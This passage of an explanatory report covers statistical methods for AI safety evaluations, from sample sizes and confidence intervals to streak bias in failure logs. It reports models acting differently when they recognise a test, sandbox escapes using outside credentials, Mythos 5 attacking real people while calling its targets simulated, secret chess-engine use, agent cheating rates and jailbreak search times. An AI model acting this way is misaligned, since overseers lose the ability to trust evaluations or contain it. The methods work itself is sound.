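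Rotating judges is a cheaper remedy. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models answer questions from a general chat benchmark and judge one another's answers. With one randomly chosen judge, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of resamples. Giving each judge an equal share of the answers reduced this to 20% with the same number of judgments. Rotation doesn't remove mistakes that all the judges share, so it can't replace human labels.

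### Ten successes, one flaw

When an attack succeeds, red-teamers try it on other goals or change it slightly, and they drop attacks that fail. Their logs therefore contain real runs of successes even if the model never changes. A test for clustering would correctly detect these runs, but it could not show whether they came from changes in the model or from the testers' habits.

Suppose a tester tries 60 unrelated ideas without success and the 61st works. The tester then uses that idea on 12 more goals and succeeds on 9. Only one of the 61 ideas worked, a rate of 1.6%, but the log contains 10 successes in 73 attempts, or 14%, and the last 13 attempts look like a sudden drop in the model's safety. The 95% interval for the 1.6% rate is wide, from under 0.1% to about 9%, because it is based on a single working idea.

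Both figures can be useful. The ten successes show how many goals the flaw exposes, and the one flaw shows how hard it was to find. An analyst can count distinct flaws in several ways:

- **By ancestry.** Testers record which earlier attempt each attack came from, and the analyst counts each family once. This is cheap, but two families may exploit the same weakness.
- **By written rule.** Two people group the successes separately, without knowing which version they came from, and then compare their groupings. The AI Incident Database's rule for "variants" is a similar idea.
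- **By repair.** The developer fixes one flaw and replays every saved success. Attacks that stop working together probably shared a flaw, although a broad fix can block several flaws at once.
- **By overlap.** Two teams search independently. If one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 4 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. Both teams tend to find the easy flaws, which makes this estimate too low, and an overlap of 3 instead of 4 would raise it to 40.

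Another measure is the time testers need to find a flaw, which doesn't reward them for reusing one. AISI measures how long its red-teamers take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) reports that this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. But single search times vary a lot. If two models are equally safe and the chance of finding a flaw is constant from minute to minute, the second search will take at least four times as long as the first in one case out of five, and at least 40 times as long in only 2.4% of cases. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for a 40-fold rise, but the comparison also requires the testers' skill and methods to be comparable.

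Replaying old attacks on a new version favors the new version, because testers saved those attacks partly for their luck. Suppose testers send 1,000 prompts, each with an independent 5% chance of success, and save the 50 that work. If they send those 50 to the same model again, only two or three will work, and the model will appear to have improved by 95%. Testers should therefore replay the saved attacks on the old version too, and compare the two replays. To find out whether new flaws have appeared, they also need to spend equal effort searching for new attacks on both versions, preferably without knowing which is which.

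### Models that recognize a test

Even perfectly matched tests can mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes in one test before release. A model can consider this without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses a narrower measure from Anthropic's audits, which counts only cases where awareness of a test appeared to influence a choice. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

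A small experiment shows how much it can matter. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior:

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

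The newer model cheats less than the older one, by 40% without the line and by 87% with it. The size of the improvement therefore depends heavily on how much the task looks like a test. This was one artificial task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

Measured failure rates can also fall just because newer models recognize tests more often. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time in use and on tests it doesn't recognize, but only 2% of the time on tests it does. If it recognizes 30% of tests, its failure rate in testing is 7.6%. If the next version recognizes 90%, that rate drops to 2.8%, although the failure rate in use is still 10%.

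The bias can go the other way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) found that all six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what it was testing did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. This may explain why peralice's line had such an effect, since it also hinted at what the benchmark measured. A model can also act harmfully while reasoning that its targets are simulated. During AISI's security tests in July, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had no part in the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the test in simulation. As in the original incident,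 the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this.

An analyst therefore can't assume that tests understate failure rates and adjust them all upward. It is better to measure the effect for each version by adding a cue about the test's purpose to a random half of the runs. Comparing transcripts in which the model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't gives weaker evidence, because the tasks that look most like tests may also be easier or harder than the others. If the cue changes the failure rate much more in one version than in the other, the analyst should compare the versions on records of real use before concluding that either is safer.

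## Working out how many trials a comparison needs

Two tests that measure the same thing may still be too small to show whether a model has changed. The alarm at 10 failures in 100 prompts missed a doubling of the failure rate from 5% to 10% almost half the time, even though the lab in that example knew the old rate exactly. A lab that has to estimate both rates needs several times as many trials.

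### The formula for two rates

If the trials are independent, the number needed for each version is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates the analyst wants to tell apart, and p(1 − p) is the variance of a single trial. The value z₁ sets the false-alarm rate and is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% level, which counts false alarms in either direction. The value z₂ sets the power and is 0.84 for 80%.

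An observed difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Observed differences scatter around the true one, so if the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the test would detect it only half the time. For the test to detect it 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all.

| Failure rates | Difference | Trials per version |
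|---|---|---|
| 3.1% and 39% | 35.9 points | about 20 |
| 5% and 15% | 10 points | 140 |
| 5% and 10% | 5 points | 430 |
| 50% and 55% | 5 points | 1,560 |
| 1% and 2% | 1 point | 2,300 |
| 5% and 6% | 1 point | 8,200 |
| 3.1% and 3.3% | 0.2 points | 122,000 |

(The formula is too rough for the top row and gives 17, so that figure comes from an exact calculation.)

The formula squares the difference between the two failure rates, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials. Detecting a doubling of a low failure rate requires enough trials of the old version to produce about 22 or 23 failures. That takes 430 trials at a rate of 5% and 2,300 at 1%. Raising the power from 80% to 90% adds a third to any of these numbers. If a very long log has already established that the old rate is 5%, the analyst needs only a little over 200 trials of the new version to detect a doubling.

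A test with too few trials also exaggerates the changes it detects. With 100 trials per version, the chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% is only 27%. The observed difference usually has to be about seven points to count as significant, so a lab that acts only on significant results will overestimate the five-point rise.

Mistakes by the judge make differences harder to detect. The judge described earlier, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 3%, turns true rates of 5% and 10% into observed rates of 7.4% and 11.7%. The difference shrinks and the variance grows, so the number of trials needed rises from 430 to about 710. Running more trials reduces sampling error but not the other parts of total evaluation error.

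These numbers assume that the analyst fixes the number of trials in advance and analyzes the results once, at the end. Stopping early requires other methods, and searching for clustering requires both other methods and different sample sizes.

### Two models at about 3%

The bottom row of the table is a real case. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the model was less likely to escape in controlled tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the rates. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

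A percentage alone doesn't show how many scenarios were tested. A failure rate of 3.1% could be one failure in 32 scenarios, and 3.3% could be one in 30. Even so, the fall from 39% is convincing for almost any plausible number of scenarios. If each model had faced only 31, with 12 failures for Mythos 5 and one for Mythos 5.2, chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in a thousand. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the fall, though better recognition of tests could partly explain it.

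The ranking of Mythos 5.2 above Opus 5.5, however, could easily be due to chance. Suppose each model faced 1,000 scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 failed 31 while Opus 5.5 failed 33. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.7 points in favor of Mythos 5.2 to 1.3 points in favor of Opus 5.5. If the true failure rates were 3.1% and 3.3%, a test of that size would detect the difference 6% of the time, barely more often than it would find a difference between models with equal rates. The worse model's failure rate would have to be about 6% for the test to have a reasonable chance of detecting the difference. For anyone choosing between them, the two models are effectively tied on this test.

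### When there are few trials

The usual 95% interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent outcomes approximately follows a bell curve. With few trials or a rate near zero, the distribution of possible results is lopsided. The interval's width also depends on the observed rate, so a test that finds too few failures by chance gives an interval that is too low and too narrow. A test with no failures gives an interval from 0% to 0%, even though the true failure rate may be above zero.

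Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests to measure how often different kinds of interval contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 tests of each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also did badly on small tests.

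Safety tests tend to be harder than that average suggests, because their failure rates are usually close to zero. With a true rate of 5% and 40 trials, the usual interval contains that rate 87% of the time. Nearly all the misses come from tests that happened to produce no failures.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval includes every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising, and it calculates the standard error separately for each candidate rate. For an observed rate r in n trials, its ends are

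[ r + z²/2n ± z √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The other is a Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that all rates from 0% to 100% are equally likely and then updates on the results. A third method, the Clopper–Pearson or "exact" interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

Here are all four for a test with 2 failures in 40 trials, and for a test of the same size with none:

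| Method | 2 failures in 40 | No failures in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | −1.8% to 11.8% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 1.4% to 16.5% | 0% to 8.8% |
| Bayesian | 1.5% to 16.5% | 0.1% to 8.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.6% to 16.9% | 0% to 8.8% |

The usual interval includes impossible negative rates, and its upper end is almost five percentage points too low. The other three intervals have nearly the same upper end, which is generally the end that matters for safety. On this evidence, the model could fail anywhere from about one time in 70 to one time in six.

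Suppose the lab now runs 40 trials of the next version. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value, which is the chance that the failures would split at least this unevenly if they were distributed at random among all 80 trials. The new version would have to fail at least 9 times, against the earlier version's 2, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Bowyer and colleagues found Fisher's test too cautious in small samples, and their Bayesian comparison is a little more sensitive. With 8 failures against 2, it gives a 97.6% probability that the new version is worse, while Fisher's test gives a p-value of 8.7%. With 40 trials of each version, either method can detect only an increase of roughly fourfold or more.

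Precision depends more on the number of failures than on the number of trials. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) illustrates this with an example of checking a judge, in which a natural sample of 100 outputs contains only two defects. If the judge misses one, its measured detection rate drops by 50 percentage points. Drawing 40 outputs from each category and reweighting the results avoids this.

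### No failures at all

A long run of clean trials sets an upper limit on the failure rate, and the limit is easy to derive. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three". With no failures in 300 trials, the upper bound is about 1%, and to bring it down to 0.1% takes 3,000. (The bound is one-sided, so it is lower than the upper end of a two-sided interval, for which the 3 becomes 3.7.)

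A model can fail such a test even when its true failure rate is well below the limit. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, gets through 300 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. Even at 0.1%, it passes only 74% of the time. A lab that wants to demonstrate a rate below 1% should therefore plan for some failures. With one failure, the lab needs about 475 trials in total to reach the same bound.

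The rule also doesn't apply if someone chose the 300 trials because they had no failures. The streak formula gives a 37% chance that a log of 10,000 independent trials with a 2% failure rate contains at least 300 passes in a row. An analyst who found that streak afterwards and applied the rule of three would conclude that the failure rate was below 1%, when the true rate was 2%.

A small sample can be enough to show a difference if the effect is large. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, had OpenAI's Astra play chess in a test of "your ability", and the model secretly used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added a definition saying that the ability meant the model's own thinking, the model used the engine in none of 5 attempts. Five attempts are weak evidence about the new rate, which could still be as high as 45%. (The rule of three would give 60%, but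 it is inaccurate for so few trials.) But if the definition had made no difference, the chance of all five engine-free attempts falling in the second group would be 1 in 53,130. The definition almost certainly changed the model's behavior in this game. More runs of the same game would show by how much, but not whether the effect extends to other tasks.

### Running both versions on the same items

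Some prompts are hard for every model to resist, and others are easy. If two versions of a model face different prompts, one may get a harder set by chance. Giving both the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt removes much of this noise. Miller's 2024 paper recommends such paired comparisons.

In the sample-size formula, pairing subtracts twice the covariance of the two versions' results from the variance:

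p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

where ρ is the correlation between the versions' outcomes on the same prompt. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, telling 5% from 10% takes about 230 prompts instead of 430. If the correlation is zero, pairing neither helps nor hurts.

An invented example shows how this can change a conclusion. An old version fails on 20 of 200 prompts and a new one on 10. Treating these as separate samples gives a difference of 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance. But suppose the log shows which prompts failed:

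| | New version fails | New version passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version fails** | 8 | 12 |
| **Old version passes** | 2 | 178 |

The 186 prompts on which the versions agree don't show which is better. The new version did better on 12 of the 14 on which they disagree. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur 1.3% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test. Readers can't run it if a lab publishes only the totals, 20 and 10.

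Pairing could not make the comparison of Mythos 5.2 with Opus 5.5 workable. Telling a 3.1% failure rate from a 3.3% one would take about 3,900 scenarios even in the most favorable case, where Opus 5.5 fails in every scenario where Mythos 5.2 fails and in a few others.

For paired tests with few items, Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard interval again contained the true difference too rarely. They recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the paired results.

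### Many runs of a few scenarios

Realistic agent tasks are expensive to build, so testers often write a few and run each many times. Like repeats of one prompt, these runs are not independent, so each adds less information than a new scenario would. If there are m runs per scenario and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is ρ, the total number of runs is worth

total runs / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

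independent trials. The correlation is 0 if every scenario has the same failure rate, and 1 if each scenario either always or never produces a failure. With an average failure rate of 5%, a correlation of 0.3 means that the scenarios' own rates have a standard deviation of about 12 points.

| Design, with a correlation of 0.3 | Total runs | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|
| 25 scenarios, 5 runs each | 125 | 57 |
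| 25 scenarios, 40 runs each | 1,000 | 79 |
| 200 scenarios, 5 runs each | 1,000 | 455 |

Running each of the 25 scenarios 40 times instead of 5 takes eight times as many runs but adds the equivalent of only 22 independent trials. The testers can't get beyond the equivalent of 83 independent trials by repeating the same 25 scenarios. Using the same 1,000 runs to test 200 scenarios five times each is nearly six times as informative as testing 25 scenarios 40 times each.

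This penalty applies to conclusions about agent tasks in general, of which the 25 scenarios are a sample. An analyst who only wants to know whether a new version behaves differently on these 25 can treat them as fixed, in which case extra runs do help. With 1,000 runs and a 5% failure rate, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points for tasks in general but only 0.6 for the fixed set. A lab can therefore establish fairly easily that behavior has changed on its own test and still have little idea how large the change will be elsewhere.

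The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, has this design. One of its benchmarks runs models as agents on ordinary tasks and scores each model by the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. With one variant per scenario, each model would have 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, so some scenarios probably have more than one variant.

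The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as 140 independent trials would give. As an illustration, assume that every model's score is worth 140 independent trials and that the scores are independent of one another:

| Model compared with Opus 5.5 | Score | Difference | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 3.3 points | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 3.9 points | 2.8 | 1.4 |
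| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 10.0 points | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 46.8 points | 4.5 | 10 |

Faisal writes that the intervals are wide "but the pattern is clear". That is right about the ends of the ranking. Opus 5.5 cheats less than Opus 5, and Grok 4.7 cheats far more than either. But these figures don't establish that Opus 5.5 cheats more than Astra or less than Neon. Neon's 8.0% lies just outside the interval for Opus 5.5, but Neon's score is uncertain too. So although OpenAI and Anthropic hold the top seven places, another set of 25 scenarios might change that.

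All the models faced the same scenarios, and Gray Swan publishes the data by model and environment, so a paired analysis could separate some of these neighbors. With so few scenarios, though, the choice of method matters. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with grouped questions, even standard errors corrected for the grouping gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage.

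The tracker also provides a rough check on the sandbox result. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 scored 4.1% for cheating, the same as Opus 5.5. Cheating and using files from outside a sandbox are different behaviors, but neither result is a reason to rank one of these models above the other.

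Grouping matters even with millions of trials. In Gray Swan's public red-teaming challenge of November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of them succeeded. Treating the attempts as independent gives a standard error of less than a hundredth of a percentage point. But each person made about 1,260 attempts on average, and skilled attackers succeed more often than beginners. If everyone made the same number of attempts, a correlation of only 0.01 between attempts by the same person would make the 5.7 million equivalent to about 420,000 independent attempts, and a correlation of 0.1 would make them equivalent to about 45,000.

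### Gaps between neighbors on a leaderboard

Readers of a leaderboard can compare every model with every other, and each extra comparison adds to the chance of a false alarm. The paper on *evalci*, published in July 2026, illustrates this with nine older models' scores on MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The scores range from 69.4% to 89.9%. Nine models make 36 pairs, so if all nine were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would give nearly two false alarms on average.

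The reanalysis used Holm's correction, which ranks the pairs by p-value. The smallest p-value has to be below 5%/36, the next below 5%/35, and so on. At the first pair that misses its threshold, that pair and all the remaining ones count as not significant. Of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking, three failed, or a little over a third:

| Neighbors | Gap | Significant after correction |
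|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 0.8 points | No |
| Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | No |
| GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B | 1.5 | Yes |
| The other four pairs | 1.8 to 6.2 | Yes |

By the normal approximation, the three gaps have p-values between about 2% and 3%, so each would have passed a test on its own. Together they failed because the smallest p-value had to be below 5%/3, or about 1.7%, and it narrowly missed.

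The reanalysis also had to treat the models' scores as separate samples, because the answers to individual questions were not public. The *evalci* paper acknowledges that a paired test could only have reduced the number of failures. A correlation of about 0.1 between two models' results on the same question would probably make all three gaps significant. The real correlation is likely higher, because some questions are harder for every model. The reanalysis is good evidence that readers can't judge gaps of about a point from published totals, but weak evidence that those models were equally good.

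Anyone planning a leaderboard can allow for this beforehand. A single unpaired comparison needs about 23,000 questions to detect a gap of 0.8 points near 90% with 80% power. Comparing all nine models, with the strictest threshold of 5%/36 for each pair, roughly doubles that number. An analyst who chooses one pair to compare before seeing any scores does not need the stricter threshold.

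## The hot-hand dispute and the bias in counting what follows a streak

Comparing two versions of a model can show that its failure rate has changed, but not whether one failure makes the next more likely. The obvious check for such clustering, counting how many of the trials right after a failure also fail, is biased. Psychologists did the equivalent with basketball shots in 1985, and nobody noticed the bias for about 30 years.

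### The 1985 experiment

Most basketball players and fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky (1985), in *The Hot Hand in Basketball*, tested this with 26 players from Cornell University's teams. Each player took up to 100 shots, with money at stake, from a distance where the experimenters expected about half to go in. The players changed position after every shot, and there were no defenders.

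For each player, the psychologists compared the hit rate after three hits in a row with the hit rate after three misses in a row. The averages were 49% and 45%, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.49). They also found no hot hand in records of professional games and free throws. They concluded that shooting was like coin tossing and called belief in the hot hand "a powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". This became the standard view in psychology and economics.

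### Three coin flips

The test assumed that a player with a constant hit rate would score equally well, on average, after hits and after misses. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved that this is wrong. Their simplest example is a fair coin that someone flips three times, writing down the result of every flip that comes straight after a head:

| Sequence | Flips written down | Share of heads |
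|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | undefined |
| TTH | none | undefined |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The six sequences with something written down are equally likely, so the expected share of heads is

(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12

or about 42%. The coin is fair and has no memory, but heads still seem less likely after a head.

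The bias disappears if we pool the flips instead of averaging the shares. The table has eight written-down flips, and four of them are heads. The average of the shares is lower because it weights every sequence equally, however many flips it contributed. HHH contributes two heads but counts no more than HTT, which contributes one tail.

Gilovich and colleagues calculated a percentage for each player and then averaged the percentages, which gave every sequence the same weight. An analyst with only one log has the same problem, because that log is like one row of the table picked at random, and its expected share is 5/12.

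### Where the bias comes from

Part of the bias comes from sampling without replacement. Suppose a log of 50 trials contains 3 failures. When an analyst looks at the trial after a failure, only 2 failures remain among the other 49 trials. The expected failure rate for that trial is therefore 2/49, or 4.1%, although the rate in the whole log is 6%.

The rest of the bias comes from overlap between streaks, which matters when the analyst looks at what follows two or more hits in a row. Suppose a player has just made three shots. If the next shot also goes in, shots two to four form another streak of three, so the shot after that counts too. If it misses, none of the three shots after it can count. A recorded hit therefore tends to share its sequence with other recorded shots, which reduces its weight in that sequence's hit rate, while a recorded miss is more often the only recorded shot in its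 sequence. Miller and Sanjurjo found that overlap has a stronger effect than sampling without replacement.

Simonsohn (2020), in *The Hot-Hand Artifact for Dummies & Behavioral Scientists*, illustrates overlapping streaks with a coin that always lands heads ten times and then tails once. The flip after the first nine heads of a run is always a head. But heads two to ten are also nine in a row, and the flip after them is always a tail. Anyone who counts every set of nine consecutive heads will therefore find that a head follows only half the time.

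The general proof uses the same idea. If we pick one of the recorded flips at random, it is more likely to be a tail than the coin's true odds suggest. When a recorded flip is a head, the next flip is recorded too, so there are more flips to choose from and the head is less likely to be picked. A tail ends the streak, so the next flip is not recorded. The only exception is the last flip of the sequence, because no flip follows it that could be recorded.

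### How large the bias is

For streaks of one, Miller and Sanjurjo give an exact formula. If each of n independent trials succeeds with probability p, the expected share of successes straight after a success is

E = [n/(n − 1)] × [p − (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/n] / [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹]

For three flips of a fair coin, the middle bracket is 1/2 − 7/24 = 5/24. Multiplying by 3/2 gives 5/16, and dividing by 3/4 gives 5/12, as in the table.

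Janisch (2024), in *Alternative proof for the bias of the hot hand statistic*, gives an equivalent formula that is easier to read:

E = p / [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹] − (1 − p)/(n − 1)

The first term is slightly above p because sequences in which no trial follows a success are excluded. The second term brings the result below p and shrinks as the sequence gets longer.

There is no simple formula for longer streaks, but the bias grows quickly with their length. Ritzwoller and Romano (2021), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, simulated 100 shots by a player who makes each with probability one half:

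| Streak length | Rate after hits minus overall rate | Rate after hits minus rate after misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 points | −1.0 points |
| 2 | −1.6 | −3.2 |
| 3 | −4.1 | −8.0 |
| 4 | −9.0 | −17.7 |

The 1985 experiment used streaks of three, shown in the last column. A shooter whose chance of hitting never changes would be expected to have a hit rate eight percentage points lower after three hits than after three misses.

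### The same bias in failure data

To apply the formula to a test log, treat a failure as the "success". With a 5% failure rate and 50 independent trials, the expected failure rate straight after a failure is 3.5%. The formula gives these values for other cases:

| True failure rate | 50 trials | 200 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 4.9% |
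| 20% | 18.4% | 19.6% | 19.9% |

The bias is most serious when failures are few. A log of 1,000 trials is long enough to study what follows a single failure, but at a 5% failure rate it contains only two or three chances to see what follows two failures in a row. The expected measured failure rate after such a pair is again only about 3.5%.

This can hide real clustering. Suppose the long-run failure rate is 5%, but a failure raises the chance that the next trial fails to 7%. In tests of 50 trials, the observed rate after a failure would average about 5%, which looks like no clustering at all. If a failure doubled the chance to 10%, the average would be about 7%, so the effect would look less than half its true size. (These figures are approximate calculations made for illustration.)

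A single short test is very weak evidence either way. If the trials are independent, about 88% of the 50-trial tests with a failure before the last trial contain no two failures in a row, so their observed rate of failure immediately after a failure is zero.

A lab with many short tests can pool the trials that follow failures instead of averaging the tests' rates. This removes nearly all of the bias if every test has the same failure rate. If the rates differ, pooling raises the rate after a failure above the overall rate. Suppose half of the tests have a 2% failure rate and half have 8%, with independent trials in each. Most failures come from the 8% tests, so the pooled rate after a failure is 6.8%, compared with 5% overall. An analyst might mistake the difference for clustering.

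A counting method that Miller and Sanjurjo describe for coin flips also avoids the bias in a single log. Applied to failures, an analyst reads the log in order until reaching a failure, records the outcome of the next trial, and resumes from the trial after that. The recorded outcome then has no effect on how many later trials count. At a 5% failure rate, this discards only about one in twenty of the usable trials. Simonsohn describes a different rule, which counts only what follows the first head of each run. Its average is exactly 1/2 for three flips but 15/28, or 54%, for four, so it makes a fair coin look slightly streaky.

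The bias also tends to push the observed failure rate after a run of passes above the true rate, so a model can look "due" for a failure. Miller and Sanjurjo point out that a forecaster who predicts a reversal after every streak, and is judged by the success rate over a few months, can be expected to beat chance even if the events are random.

### The corrected basketball results

A steady shooter should have shown a gap of −8 points in the 1985 experiment, so the observed gap of +4 was 12 points higher than expected. Miller and Sanjurjo then calculated the bias separately for each player, using the player's own hit rate and number of shots. One player never made three in a row, and the other 25 had an average gap of +3 rather than +4. Correcting for the bias raised that average to +13 points, with a standard error of 4.7. The correction was largest for players with few shots, and one who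 took only 50 went from +7 to +24.

A gap of 13 percentage points is large. The best three-point shooter in the 2015–16 NBA season was 12 points better than the median. But the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 22 points, so the experiment gives much better evidence that a gap exists than of its size. A permutation test, which avoids the bias by comparing each record with random reorderings of the same shots, also found significant streakiness.

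Miller and Sanjurjo consider 13 points a conservative estimate because three hits in a row are an unreliable sign that a player is hot. A player can also hit three in a row by luck during an ordinary spell, and counting those streaks together with the hot ones makes the measured effect smaller than the true one. This argument is sound if players do have hot spells, but it can't show that they do.

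Miller and Sanjurjo also corrected the results from four other sets of shots. One came from a 1979 shooting study by Jagacinski, Newell and Isaac, and another from Avugos and colleagues, who repeated the experiment with Olympic players in 2013. The other two came from the NBA's Three-Point Contest and an experiment that Miller and Sanjurjo ran themselves.

| Shots | Number per player | Corrected gap |
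|---|---|---|
| Avugos and colleagues | 40 | +18 points |
| Gilovich and colleagues | up to 100 | +13 |
| Three-Point Contest | 100 or more | +8 |
| Jagacinski and colleagues | 540 | +7 |
| Miller and Sanjurjo | 900 or more | +4 |

All five gaps are positive, but they shrink as the number of shots per player rises. In the top row, the correction added 20 points to a raw gap of −2, so the gap is positive only because of the correction. The players and settings also differed, which may partly explain the pattern. Still, the longer records need less correction and are less noisy, which makes 4 to 8 points a more believable average than 13 or 18.

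In *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy*, Miller and Sanjurjo (2024) acknowledge that the reversal of the 1985 result relied largely on one statistic and on too few shots to test individual players. They applied several statistics to four controlled experiments, including one in which players returned for more sessions over six months. They found strong evidence of hot hands across the experiments and in the same individuals over time.

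### One shooter out of 26

Ritzwoller and Romano accept that the bias exists but doubt that the 1985 data show much streakiness. Even if none of the 26 players had been streaky, testing each at the 5% level would give a 74% chance of at least one false alarm. After a correction for multiple tests, only one player's results were consistently significant.

That player, "Shooter 109", missed his first nine shots. Shortly afterwards he made 16 out of 17, then missed 15 out of 18, and then made 16 in a row. If his shots had been independent, a record at least this streaky would occur about once in 10,000 times. That is very hard to attribute to luck, even among 26 players. When Ritzwoller and Romano removed him and tested the rest as a group, only one of their eight tests remained significant at the 5% level.

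The surviving test compares hits after three hits with hits after three misses, which was the main comparison from the start. Removing the most extreme player after seeing the data is also bound to weaken the evidence. Miller and Sanjurjo found that five of 25 players had individually significant gaps, and Shooter 109's was the largest. Without him there are four out of 24, and chance would produce at least that many only 3% of the time. The other players therefore show some evidence of streakiness, but not enough to tell which of them were streaky.

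Ritzwoller and Romano's objection about power is stronger. They supposed that half of all players shoot 3.8 percentage points better after three hits and 3.8 points worse after three misses, which they regard as a generous assumption given how much NBA players differ. The average gap across all players would then be 3.8 points, less than one standard error in the 1985 experiment. They calculated that none of the four controlled experiments they examined could reliably detect a gap that small. Small experiments exaggerate the effects they do detect, so the 13 points may be too high, but failing to find streakiness in so few shots would not have shown that it was absent.

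Ritzwoller and Romano wrote before the 2024 study appeared, but they had seen an earlier version and noted that Miller and Sanjurjo's own experiment also had one unusually streaky player. The finding that individuals stay streaky over months answers this concern better than another analysis of the 1985 shots would, because a lucky outlier would probably not repeat the performance. It is now reasonable to conclude that some players have hot hands in controlled shooting, but it is still uncertain how many do and how strong the effect is.

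Molyneux (2017) finds it easy to believe that people get into a rhythm in very repetitive tasks, such as shooting one three-pointer after another, but argues that the effect on competitive sport is negligible. Real games are harder to study because defenders guard a hot player more closely and the player may try harder shots. In the original game data, players did worse after hits, but later studies found that this drop disappeared once they partly controlled for defense and shot location. AI incident records have a similar problem. If a developer blocks a prompt after it causes one failure, a second failure may never occur, and the record will look less clustered than it would have without the block.

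### Whether people overestimate streaks

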